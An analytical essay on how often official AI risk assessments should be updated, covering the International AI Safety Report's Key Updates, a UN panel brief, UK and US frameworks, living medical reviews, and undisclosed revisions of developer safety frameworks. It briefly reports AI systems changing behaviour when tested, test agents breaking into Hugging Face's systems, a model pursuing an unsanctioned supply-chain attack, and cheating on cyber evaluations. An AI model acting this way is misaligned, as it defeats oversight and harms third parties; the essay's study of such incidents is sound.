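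This warning is honest but difficult to use. The main text runs to more than 200 pages, and the note does not list which of its judgments o3 had weakened. Bengio named cyber attacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use as areas where the trend could matter, and these cover a large part of the report. A civil servant who turned straight to the chapter on cyber attacks, 60 pages after the note, could easily miss the warning.

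Evidence about o3's practical abilities arrived within months, including METR's April 2025 estimate of the model's time horizon. By then the report was finished and the first Key Update was half a year away, so Bengio had no obvious place to include it.

### How a Key Update works

In *First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain the new format by saying that AI moves too fast "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". They write that important changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

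Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give a fuller argument in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published the same day. They point out that reasoning models were new in January 2025 and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people used them every day. Bengio and his colleagues worry that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast the whole field is moving. A dated comparison with the previous report corrects for this by showing the old number beside the new one.

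A Key Update covers only part of the scope of a full edition. The first is about capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyber attacks, jobs and the oversight of AI systems. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews safeguards and risk management. It leaves out society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and refers readers to the forthcoming 2026 edition for that.

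Bengio chaired both updates, and their lead writers were Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, who also led the writing of the 2026 edition. The writing groups were smaller, with 16 people for the first update and 11 for the second. The same expert panel gave technical feedback.

The article describes the first update as having the "backing of 30 countries". That is stronger than the update's own wording, which includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported its development. A company that adopts a Key Update as its baseline can say that experts from many countries had a chance to correct it, but not that their governments agree with it.

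The shorter format did not obviously reduce the publication lag. The first update gives scores for one test as of August 2025, so they were about two months old on publication, much like the evidence in a full edition. But the shorter interval between publications meant that readers got the scores in October instead of the following February.

### What the first update changed

The update and the article report large gains on several tests:

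| Test | Earlier result | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-written questions in over 100 subjects | About 5% | About 25% |
| FrontierMath: problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond: PhD-level science questions | About 75% | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | About 40% | Over 60% |
| Length of software task completed half the time | About 40 minutes | Over two hours |

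Bengio and colleagues date the starting score of 5% on Humanity's Last Exam to the beginning of 2025 in the article, but in the update itself they attribute a score of under 5% to models released in early 2024. By the update's dating, the rise took about a year and a half, so progress was only about half as fast as the article implies.

The article and the update also give different figures for task length, but the growth rates they imply are nearly the same. The article says the time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, and the update says it grew from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. If both end at GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, the doubling time is 3.9 months by the article's figures and 4.1 months by the update's.

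The update also revised the risk assessments, for example by recording developers' new safeguards against biological misuse. On cyber attacks, the article cites a study in which the best models' first-attempt success rate at reproducing known software flaws with a working exploit rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Laboratory studies had also found that some models recognised when they were being tested and changed their behaviour, which makes other test results a little less reliable.

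Some judgments had barely changed. Despite wide adoption, AI had had little effect on overall employment and wages, and models still succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. Without an update, a reader of the January report could not have known whether these cautious judgments still held after reasoning models arrived.

The October figures also went out of date quickly. Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), about four times the score presented as striking progress eleven months earlier. By May 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure the newest models' abilities on software tasks.

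### One update for each subject

The two Key Updates covered different subjects, so each subject was updated only once during the year. Readers following AI capabilities got an update in October 2025 and nothing more until February. Readers following safeguards waited nearly ten months for the second Key Update, which came less than a week before the cut-off for the next full edition. The second update was therefore partly an early release of material for the 2026 edition. Readers still got this material ten weeks sooner, but it would have been more useful to them in the summer.

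The January 2025 report also has sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but neither Key Update focused on them. The 2026 edition then dropped all four subjects to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the January 2025 sections remain the series' last full treatment of them. The narrower scope had a reasonable basis, since the UN was setting up a panel with a broader one, but it means that the 2026 edition does not fully replace the January 2025 report.

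A reader also has to combine documents that use different measures. The first Key Update reports that AI systems can complete coding tasks of over two hours, while the 2026 edition, published less than four months later, reports that AI agents can "reliably complete" some coding tasks of about half an hour. The shorter time likely reflects a stricter standard rather than a decline in ability, since the update gives a 50% time horizon and "reliably" probably refers to a higher threshold such as 80%.

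The Key Updates are separate documents, so the January 2025 report still contains its original judgments, with no mark beside the ones that the updates overtook. The UK government has labelled its page for that report "withdrawn", but only because the series has moved to its own website. A visitor could wrongly conclude that the government has retracted the findings, or could download the file without learning that two updates exist.

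### What the 2026 edition took in

The second edition incorporated the updates. Its list of key developments includes the mathematics results and the safeguards against biological misuse from the first update, and the second update's finding that 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models. The edition also has a section on society's resilience, as promised in the second update.

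Bengio and colleagues also added material that neither update contained. They worked with the OECD on four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of capabilities. Every section now has a part on what has changed since the last report and another on gaps in the evidence. The parts on changes make the report easier to use as a baseline, because a company that relied on the 2025 edition can go straight to them. But they compare with January 2025, so a company that had already revised its assessment after the November update would have to work out for itself which findings were new since then.

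The new edition began to go out of date as quickly as the first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the edition came out. If the report's half-hour figure refers to an 80% success rate, METR's estimate for that model was more than twice as long. This time the report had no Chair's note to warn readers, and no Key Update followed.

### The UN panel's schedule

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), an August resolution, created a panel of 40 experts to assess AI and requires it to produce one summary report a year. The panel can also issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. It reports on its work to the General Assembly up to twice a year, but those sessions are for hearing governments' views and need not include new evidence.

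The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio as one of its two co-chairs, according to its *FAQ*. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days later and five days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The panel promises to update the report "progressively throughout the year" and accepts that any snapshot of this field "requires a commitment to revision" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It plans to do this through consultations and thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The next annual report is due for a second conference in New York in May 2027, so this timetable is also set by diplomatic meetings.

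Before the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that working groups publish reports twice a year, as well as special reports on urgent topics, and that the annual report build on these. Working groups could release a preliminary draft as soon as they approved it and a final version after wider consultation. The resolution kept the special reports but did not require the twice-yearly ones, so the panel has no duty to publish anything between annual reports, and readers can't plan around a date for the next brief.

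The panel's first brief came quickly, on 21 September 2026, 82 days after the preliminary report. The first update to the first International AI Safety Report took 259 days. The brief concerns an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the incident to between May and July 2026, so the brief appeared between seven and 12 weeks after it ended.

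The panel saved time by releasing an advance unedited version and by focusing on one event. It also had a deadline, since world leaders were meeting in New York that week. A brief as broad as the first Key Update would probably take longer.

Even so, this is better than some people expected of the UN. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that a separate body should keep assessing the risks of advanced AI every year, because a UN process would be slower and less technical. Under its proposal, UN reports would follow a cycle of several years. The UN panel instead has an annual cycle, and in 2026 it published an interim update while the separate report had none.

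In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the other report that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. In September, the panel found in its brief that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the agents, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

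The two documents define loss of control differently, however. In the February report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a definition that is easier to meet, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people eventually stopped does not contradict the February report's sentence under that report's definition, though it makes the sentence less reassuring. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so he is well placed to say whether the earlier judgment still stands. A Key Update would have been the natural place to do so.

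## Rolling revision and living documents

Key Updates leave the original report unchanged. A publisher can instead revise the assessment itself. Readers then find everything in one place, but they need to know which parts are current, which they cannot learn from a date at the top of the page.

The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) is now marked "Updated 28 April 2025", but the text still names the best-known agent "as of late 2023" and describes "Today's AI agents". A reader could easily take "today" to mean April 2025, when agents were far more capable. The only change in the government's log is the addition of a scenarios annex, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024). The annex was dated January 2024 and already 15 months old when added, and it warns that parts of it "may also soon become dated". The PDF of the main paper has only "October 2023" on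 its cover and no version number, so the same judgment on agents circulates under two dates, 18 months apart.

The newer date comes from how the government's website handles updates. *A clearer interface for "change notes"* (2013), a post on one of the government's blogs, explains that any significant update gives a page a new date and a public note, and that publishers decide which changes are significant. The website's current guidance, *Write change notes*, tells officials to say what changed and where, and gives "Guidance updated" as an example of a bad note. The discussion paper's note follows this guidance by naming the new annex. But the note appears on the paper's landing page, and the text itself shows only the date.

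Other pages have the same problem. Oliver Dowden's *Foreword* to the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register is marked "Updated 16 January 2025", six months after he left office. The page for the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024 is marked "Last updated 22 October 2025", the date on which the UK government (2024) added a link to another website.

### Three designs

Publishers have three main ways to keep an assessment current without waiting for a new edition:

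| Design | What goes in | Who decides | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling revision | A replacement for any part that has expired | Whoever is responsible for that part | One text with parts of different ages |
| Living document | New evidence that meets a published test | Named editors who follow a published procedure | One current text with numbered versions |
| Stream of findings | Each result when it is ready | The team that produced it | Many dated notes and no overall judgment |

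Rolling revision is the easiest way to maintain a single text, because nobody has to reconsider the parts that still hold. But one chapter may still depend on a claim that is no longer in another. A living document takes more work, because somebody has to keep looking for new evidence even when nothing changes. A stream is the fastest of the three, but readers have to combine the findings themselves.

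In practice, publishers use these labels loosely. An organisation can call a document "living" without ever revising it.

### NIST's framework is still at version 1.0

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) as "intended to be a living document". The first part of the framework's version number changes with a major revision and the second with a minor one. A table is supposed to record the number, date and description of every change. NIST also expects to hold a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028.

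In August 2026, more than three and a half years after publication, the framework was still at version 1.0, and NIST said on its website that a revision was in progress. This delay matters less than it would for an official assessment, because the framework is mostly about how organisations should manage risk and makes few claims about what AI can do. NIST promised to update the framework's companion guide of practical suggestions, the *AI RMF Playbook*, about twice a year.

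At least part of the revision has nothing to do with new evidence. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's table would record these removals, but a company that used the framework to decide which risks to examine would also need to know the reason for them. If the table didn't give one, the company might conclude that researchers had found misinformation to be less of a problem than they once thought.

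### Britain's risk register changes faster inside government

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to Britain. The government used to carry out that assessment in fixed rounds. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* says, for example, that the 2023 register was based on work completed in 2022. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) says the classified version has become a "dynamic assessment process", in which officials reassess risks more regularly.

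The UK government revises its risk assessments on a rolling basis. Its July 2026 progress report on resilience says that a lead department owns each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact, and that expert panels with independent chairs review the estimates (UK government, 2026). An earlier update for the Covid-19 inquiry described regular update cycles, one of which began in June 2025, and an internal platform where departments would revise their own entries (UK government, 2025). If a revision substantially raises a risk's impact, that risk becomes a priority for national emergency exercises. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from a professional body for business continuity, says officials can now update risks "as frequently as needed".

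The public has not seen the same improvement. The UK government published editions of the register on 3 August 2023, 16 January 2025 and 14 July 2026. The first gap, before the dynamic process reached the public register, was 532 days, and the second, afterwards, was 544 days. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says only that the government will update the register "at appropriate intervals".

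When a new edition appears, the guide makes it fairly easy to see what changed. For example, it says that officials raised the impact of a water supply failure to the highest level because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services. It also explains that officials assess malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

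AI does not fit easily into this system because the government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning one that does damage gradually over many years. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called it regrettable that the 2023 register left out chronic risks, including AI. The government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks in July 2025. At each update of the register, departments must also show how chronic risks such as AI make sudden events worse, so the entry on cyber attacks should reflect any change in AI's hacking ability.

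In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister replied that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios, but did not say whether the next register would include them. The department's register does not appear to be public, and loss of control is not among the new risks listed in the July guide. A company that wants to use the government's view of this risk as a baseline therefore has no current text to cite.

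### AISI's notes on individual models

The AI Security Institute publishes quickly, mostly in separate notes. Its blog carried about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, including research on methods, announcements of partnerships, and assessments of individual models such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Each post covers a specific subject and most are dated, so few become false over time the way a sentence about "current systems" does.

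Readers still have to work out which notes affect which. In July 2026, for example, AISI published findings on cheating and on token limits, which have opposite implications for its earlier cyber results. AISI's list of posts does not mark which earlier notes they affect, so someone who finds the April note on Mythos Preview through a search engine could miss both findings.

New findings can also weaken a reassuring statement in an older document. In December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. In October 2026, it published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Such an attack is not replication, so the older statement may still be correct, but its readers would want to know about the attack.

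The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a consolidated text, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI still directs website visitors to it, although later notes have made some of its claims out of date. A short list of those claims, with links to the notes, would take AISI little work and would save each reader from having to compile one.

### How medicine keeps a review living

Medical researchers have more experience with living documents than anyone in AI policy. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, using a method fixed in advance, and combines their results. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that within two years of publication, 23% of these reviews fail to reflect evidence that could change their conclusions. In 2014 researchers proposed living systematic reviews, whose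 authors keep searching for new studies and add the important ones.

Researchers who worked on vaccine reviews for a German advisory committee proposed using a living review only when the question matters to decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies arrive often enough to change the answer. The team also needs enough people to keep up and a way to reach readers.

Authors set out the rest of the procedure in a published protocol:

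- **Searches.** *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* planned weekly searches, with a monthly meeting to decide whether weekly was still necessary. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, on a slower-moving subject, plans one every three months.
- **Rewriting.** In *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, which covers a group of experimental drugs, the authors check the evidence every three months but rewrite the review only if new studies would make a substantial difference, for example to the direction, size or precision of an effect.
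- **Stopping.** *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* lists several reasons to stop: the estimates have become stable, the question no longer matters, or the money has run out. The medical journal BMJ sets a limit of two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue.

Some authors stop updating their living review without announcing it. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, a plan for a survey of the field, counts a review as no longer living once three times its planned update interval has passed without an update. Natarajan and colleagues report that in a survey of 76 living reviews, 42% of those with a schedule had passed that point. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice.

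### Why so many living reviews stalled

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, helped develop the living method and used it widely during the pandemic. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined the status of 25 of its living reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Six reviews came with a commitment to update every four to six months, and one of them was updated on schedule.

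The three researchers also compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept for Australia's treatment guidelines. The reviews covered 118 relevant trials and missed 119. More frequent updates alone would not have fixed this, because 49 of the missed trials came out between a review's submission and its publication. The median time from search to publication was 152 days. Cochrane published almost every version submitted before October 2021 within three months, but took longer than that with every version submitted later.

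Authors blamed editorial delays, lost funding, the work of sorting search results and fading commitment as the emergency passed. That workload is hard to predict. In an earlier pilot, according to Natarajan and colleagues, authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on a review. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, which reports on the pilot, found that some teams posted monthly status updates, but only one review was formally republished.

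Some of the Cochrane authors had stopped updating their reviews because they thought their conclusions still held, but they had no means of telling readers. One told De Silva and colleagues that "there is no way to show that, and nobody knows what we are thinking". Readers therefore can't distinguish a review that its authors have checked and left alone from one they have abandoned.

The method can work when an institution supports it. The Pan American Health Organization's living review of COVID-19 treatments went through 48 updates and grew from 44 studies to 924 trials.

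An AI assessment would be harder to maintain as a living document than most medical reviews. New trials of a drug usually refine the estimate of its effect until the estimate settles, whereas a new AI model replaces what researchers were studying. The closest medical parallel is probably antibody treatments for COVID-19, whose effectiveness changed as new variants of the virus appeared. The rule of stopping updates once estimates are stable would therefore rarely apply to a claim about frontier models in general, though it could apply to a claim about one named model.

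The German criteria are still useful for choosing which AI claims to keep in a living document. Claims about agents' ability to do software tasks easily qualify, because new evidence arrives with almost every model release. Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is just as important and more uncertain, but large trials are so rare that frequent searches would mostly find nothing new. The claim that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material is important but neither uncertain nor changing, so an ordinary edition can cover it.

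Frequent checking also raises the risk of a false alarm, because each new test for an effect that does not exist could wrongly find one. With ten independent tests and a 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests on accumulating data overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Natarajan and colleagues report that correcting for repeated testing is unnecessary if a review only summarises the best current evidence, but may matter if a result triggers a decision. An AI assessment used as a reference baseline could serve either purpose, depending on whether a company has tied its safeguards to it.

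### When the baseline changes under its users

Suppose a company states in March that its new model adds little to the risk described in a government's living assessment, and links to it. In June, officials rewrite the relevant paragraph to describe a much higher risk. The company now appears to be claiming that its model adds little to this higher risk, which it never assessed. An auditor who follows the link in September can't tell what the company relied on.

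Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with government documents, but there is now good evidence on a related kind of text, the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these frameworks from 12 developers, traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions, and compared the changes with each developer's own account of what it had revised.

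For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account of the changes that could leave some out. These pairs had 392 material changes, such as changes to the scope of a commitment or how binding it was. The accounts failed to disclose 64% of them by a strict standard, which requires that a reader can learn that a particular commitment changed and in which direction. By a lenient standard, which accepts even a general reference to the change, they failed to disclose 30%.

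By the strict standard, developers also did not disclose 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates", but the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In nine cases developers replaced a file without changing its web address or version label, and two of these replacements made material changes.

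The percentages depend on how one counts the changes. Grouping them by section of the document lowers the strict figure to 49%. No second person independently checked the coding. Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, including for the frameworks of Anthropic, which makes Claude. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for the study's own codes. By the strict standard, developers probably leave between half and two thirds of changes undisclosed.

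It is less clear how far this applies to governments. A company's framework contains promises, and the company may prefer to weaken them quietly. Officials have less to gain from doing that when they revise an assessment, although the NIST case shows that political pressure can also change a text. But Zhu's second explanation doesn't depend on motive: people who write change logs tend to describe a revision by its themes and lose track of individual commitments. Civil servants could easily do the same. For large changes, the British guidance on change notes calls for a summary of what changed and where, which could fail the strict standard in this way.

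New laws don't solve the problem for companies either. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. The EU's code of practice asks for a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet both requirements with a general description. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

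A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would meet that duty. In one revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic's published redline marked all five material changes, whereas its written summaries disclosed only three. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, so a reader of a 200-page assessment would also want a list of the important ones.

### Keeping the history of each claim

A government that revises an assessment continuously should give each version a permanent number and keep every old version online. The change log for Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside the company can check the log against them. If officials have to remove dangerous details from an old version, they can black out those passages and say they have done so.

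Each important claim also needs its own date, because the cover date of a rolling document applies only to the part that changed last. If the government had kept updating the 2023 claim about agents, its history might have looked like this. The versions are invented, but the numbers are METR's 50% time horizons for software tasks.

| Version | Claim | Newest model considered | Reason for the change |
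|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, October 2023 | Agents struggle to perform most tasks | GPT-4 | First version |
| 1.1, April 2025 | Agents complete about half of software tasks that take an expert 110 minutes | o3 | New model |
| 1.2, February 2026 | The same, for tasks of about 14.5 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | New model |
| 1.3, March 2026 | The same, for tasks of about 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Correction of a statistical error |

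The last column separates claims that went out of date from claims that were wrong when written. A company that had cited version 1.2 would learn from version 1.3 that the baseline had been too high from the start, not that AI had become less capable. It could then check whether the correction affected its own conclusions.

The table should also show when somebody last checked each claim, even if nothing changed. Cochrane review teams had no way to give this information. With these dates, a reader could see that officials had looked at the evidence on nuclear materials last month and left the text alone, or that nobody had looked at the evidence on chemistry for two years.

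Companies that rely on a claim need to know when it changes. The British government's website already emails people who subscribe to a page, but anyone subscribed to a long assessment would get an email about every edit. If the government let companies subscribe to individual claims, a developer that had cited only the claim about agents would get three emails between April 2025 and March 2026, each with a reason to review its own assessment.

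## How often a baseline would need updating

A dated history lets readers see how old the claims are, but officials still have to decide how often to recheck them. A simple formula gives a starting point, though it is only an illustration because it assumes that a capability grows at a steady exponential rate.

### The longest acceptable interval

A report's evidence is oldest the day before the next edition comes out, when its age equals the publication lag plus the update interval. For a yearly report with a two-month lag, that is 14 months.

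Call the lag L, the update interval U and the doubling time T, all in months. In L + U months the capability doubles (L + U)/T times, so it grows by a factor of

2^((L + U)/T)

Suppose readers can tolerate growth by a factor of k before the old text misleads them. The growth stays within that limit if the number of doublings is at most log₂(k), which gives

U ≤ T × log₂(k) − L

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that AI capability on cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. At that rate, with a two-month lag and a tolerance of one doubling (k = 2), a baseline could go up to six months between updates. The institute's later estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time reduces that maximum to 2.7 months.

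| Doubling time | Longest interval if k = 2 | Longest interval if k = 4 | Growth a yearly report would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 14 months | 3.4 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.7 months | 7.4 months | 7.9 times |
| 2.9 months | 0.9 months | 3.8 months | 28 times |

The last row uses the rough correction for AISI's low token limit. A yearly report is frequent enough only in the first row, and only for readers who can tolerate a fourfold change.

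Most readers see newer evidence than in the worst case. Someone who opens a yearly report at a random time finds evidence that is eight months old on average. By then the capability has doubled if its doubling time (T) is 8 months, and grown 3.3 times if T is 4.7 months.

How far out of date a baseline can acceptably be depends on how readers use the assessment. A hospital planning its cyber defences would underestimate attackers if the baseline were one doubling out of date. A developer using the same baseline could conclude that its new model goes far beyond what rivals already offer when it only matches them.

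Each month cut from the lag adds a month to the acceptable interval between editions. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, cutting the lag from two months to one reduces the editions needed from 4.4 a year to 3.2. The same cut would make little difference to a yearly report, because its evidence would still be 13 months old by the time the next edition came out.

If L is greater than T × log₂(k), no update schedule is frequent enough. The large laboratory trial of AI help for novices came out about 5.9 months after its last session. If the relevant capability doubled every 4.7 months, it would have more than doubled in that time, and even daily editions would have been more than one doubling out of date. The publisher would have to shorten the lag, accept a larger k, or limit the claim to the models the researchers tested.

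### How long a safety margin lasts

If models are m times below a dangerous level, the claim that they are below it holds for T × log₂(m) months after the evidence cut-off, where T is the doubling time in months. For example, models eight times below the level are three doublings away, which takes 24 months at a doubling time of eight months and about 14 months at 4.7. If the assessment is published two months after the cut-off, readers can rely on the claim for 22 or about 12 months. Officials could print the expected expiry date beside it.

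The date will be wrong if the margin is estimated wrongly. Raising the token limit on AISI's cyber tests increased the frontier time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours, a factor of seven. If an assessor using the low limit had found that the time horizon was a factor of eight below a threshold, the real margin could have been a factor of only 8/7, or about 1.14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would reach the threshold in less than a month instead of 14 months.

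Companies have had trouble measuring such margins too. In an early version of its safety policy, Anthropic called for a "6x scaling buffer" between its tests and the danger they were meant to detect (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, still recommend building margins into thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The publisher should therefore base an expiry date on a cautious estimate of the margin, and withdraw the claim early if better testing shows the margin is smaller.

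### Where the formula breaks down

Capabilities grow in jumps because developers release models one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's central estimate of its time horizon was about 2.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.5. That one release therefore exceeded a tolerance of k = 2.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra used the slower trend to forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median guess of 24 hours and a low estimate of 15 hours. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. An official who had used the same trend to schedule publications would also have had to change the schedule.

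The doubling time may also be shrinking. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. If the doubling time for cyber tasks halved from 4.7 months, the longest interval with a two-month lag and k = 2 would be about ten days. At three times the speed, no update schedule would be frequent enough. These figures are speculative, because one company's overall progress is not the same as progress in time horizons on cyber tasks, and the 4.7-month estimate may already include some of the acceleration.

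When a test is saturated, officials can no longer tell whether the capability has doubled. In May, AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. The publisher should report that the test has reached its limit and replace the test before the next scheduled edition, because until then readers would be relying on a growth rate that nobody can check.

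Some risks also depend on much more than task length. The software time horizon could double and leave a novice's chance of completing laboratory work almost unchanged. A newer model that gives better advice could raise that chance even if its time horizon is the same.

Safeguards can change while capability stays the same. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolds and new attack methods may call for new protections even around an unchanged model. A company may also switch its protections off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did this for contractors' exchanges over eleven months and disclosed it in August 2026. A capability test would not have revealed this, so an assessment that relies on filters needs a separate check that they are still on.

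### Calendar, event and threshold triggers

| Trigger | An update starts when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A fixed period has passed | A new model can overtake the text the day after publication |
| Event | A developer releases a model, or a serious incident occurs | Many events change nothing, so officials do unnecessary work |
| Threshold | A result crosses a level set in advance | It fails if the level is vague or the test is saturated |

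*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside audits of AI companies use different triggers for things that change at different speeds. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Training runs, new releases and incidents would trigger a review. Automated systems would continuously monitor the fastest-changing things, including a model's configuration and how people use it.

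Besides how fast a claim changes, they would consider how much a change affects risk, how uncertain the evidence is, and how much confidence the audit has to provide. A slow-changing claim may deserve frequent checks if an error could be catastrophic.

Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would automatically lose its status until someone reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended certificate.

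An official assessment could work the same way. For example, once a model completed a certain cyber range, the website would mark the sentences that depend on that result as "under review", even if officials needed several weeks to replace them.

It is hard to decide how large a change should count. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this for AI, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for a material error. They also warn auditors against overreacting.

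Even when a threshold is fairly detailed, it can be unclear when a model crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models up to 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

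Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for a doubled pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But an official waiting for the threshold to be clearly crossed could have acted in July or November, or could still be waiting.

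Anthropic had a similar problem in February, when it said it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automated research. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was not relying on that judgment alone. In effect, it had added an event trigger because the threshold had become hard to apply.

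The most practical approach is to update an official assessment at a fixed maximum interval, and sooner if any of a short list of events or test results occurs. Readers then get an update even if the tests saturate or nobody notices an event, and they don't have to wait for the next scheduled one after a sudden jump.

### Reporting periods in company policy and law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already combines these triggers. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. Outside this schedule, it also analyses a new model's risks when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has publicly assessed. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to do this after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

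The August report came out exactly 30 days after its coverage date. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". But a capability that doubles every 4.7 months grows only about 16% in a month. The wait for the next report matters more, and so does the wait for an independent review. METR's review appeared 83 days after the report, when the evidence was 113 days old.

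California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks once a year, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

The law's closest equivalent to a rolling assessment is its reporting rule for models that companies use internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they set and report to the office in writing (Mayer Brown, 2025). The summaries are confidential, so other companies cannot use them as a baseline, but state officials could use them to decide when a public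 assessment needs an early update.

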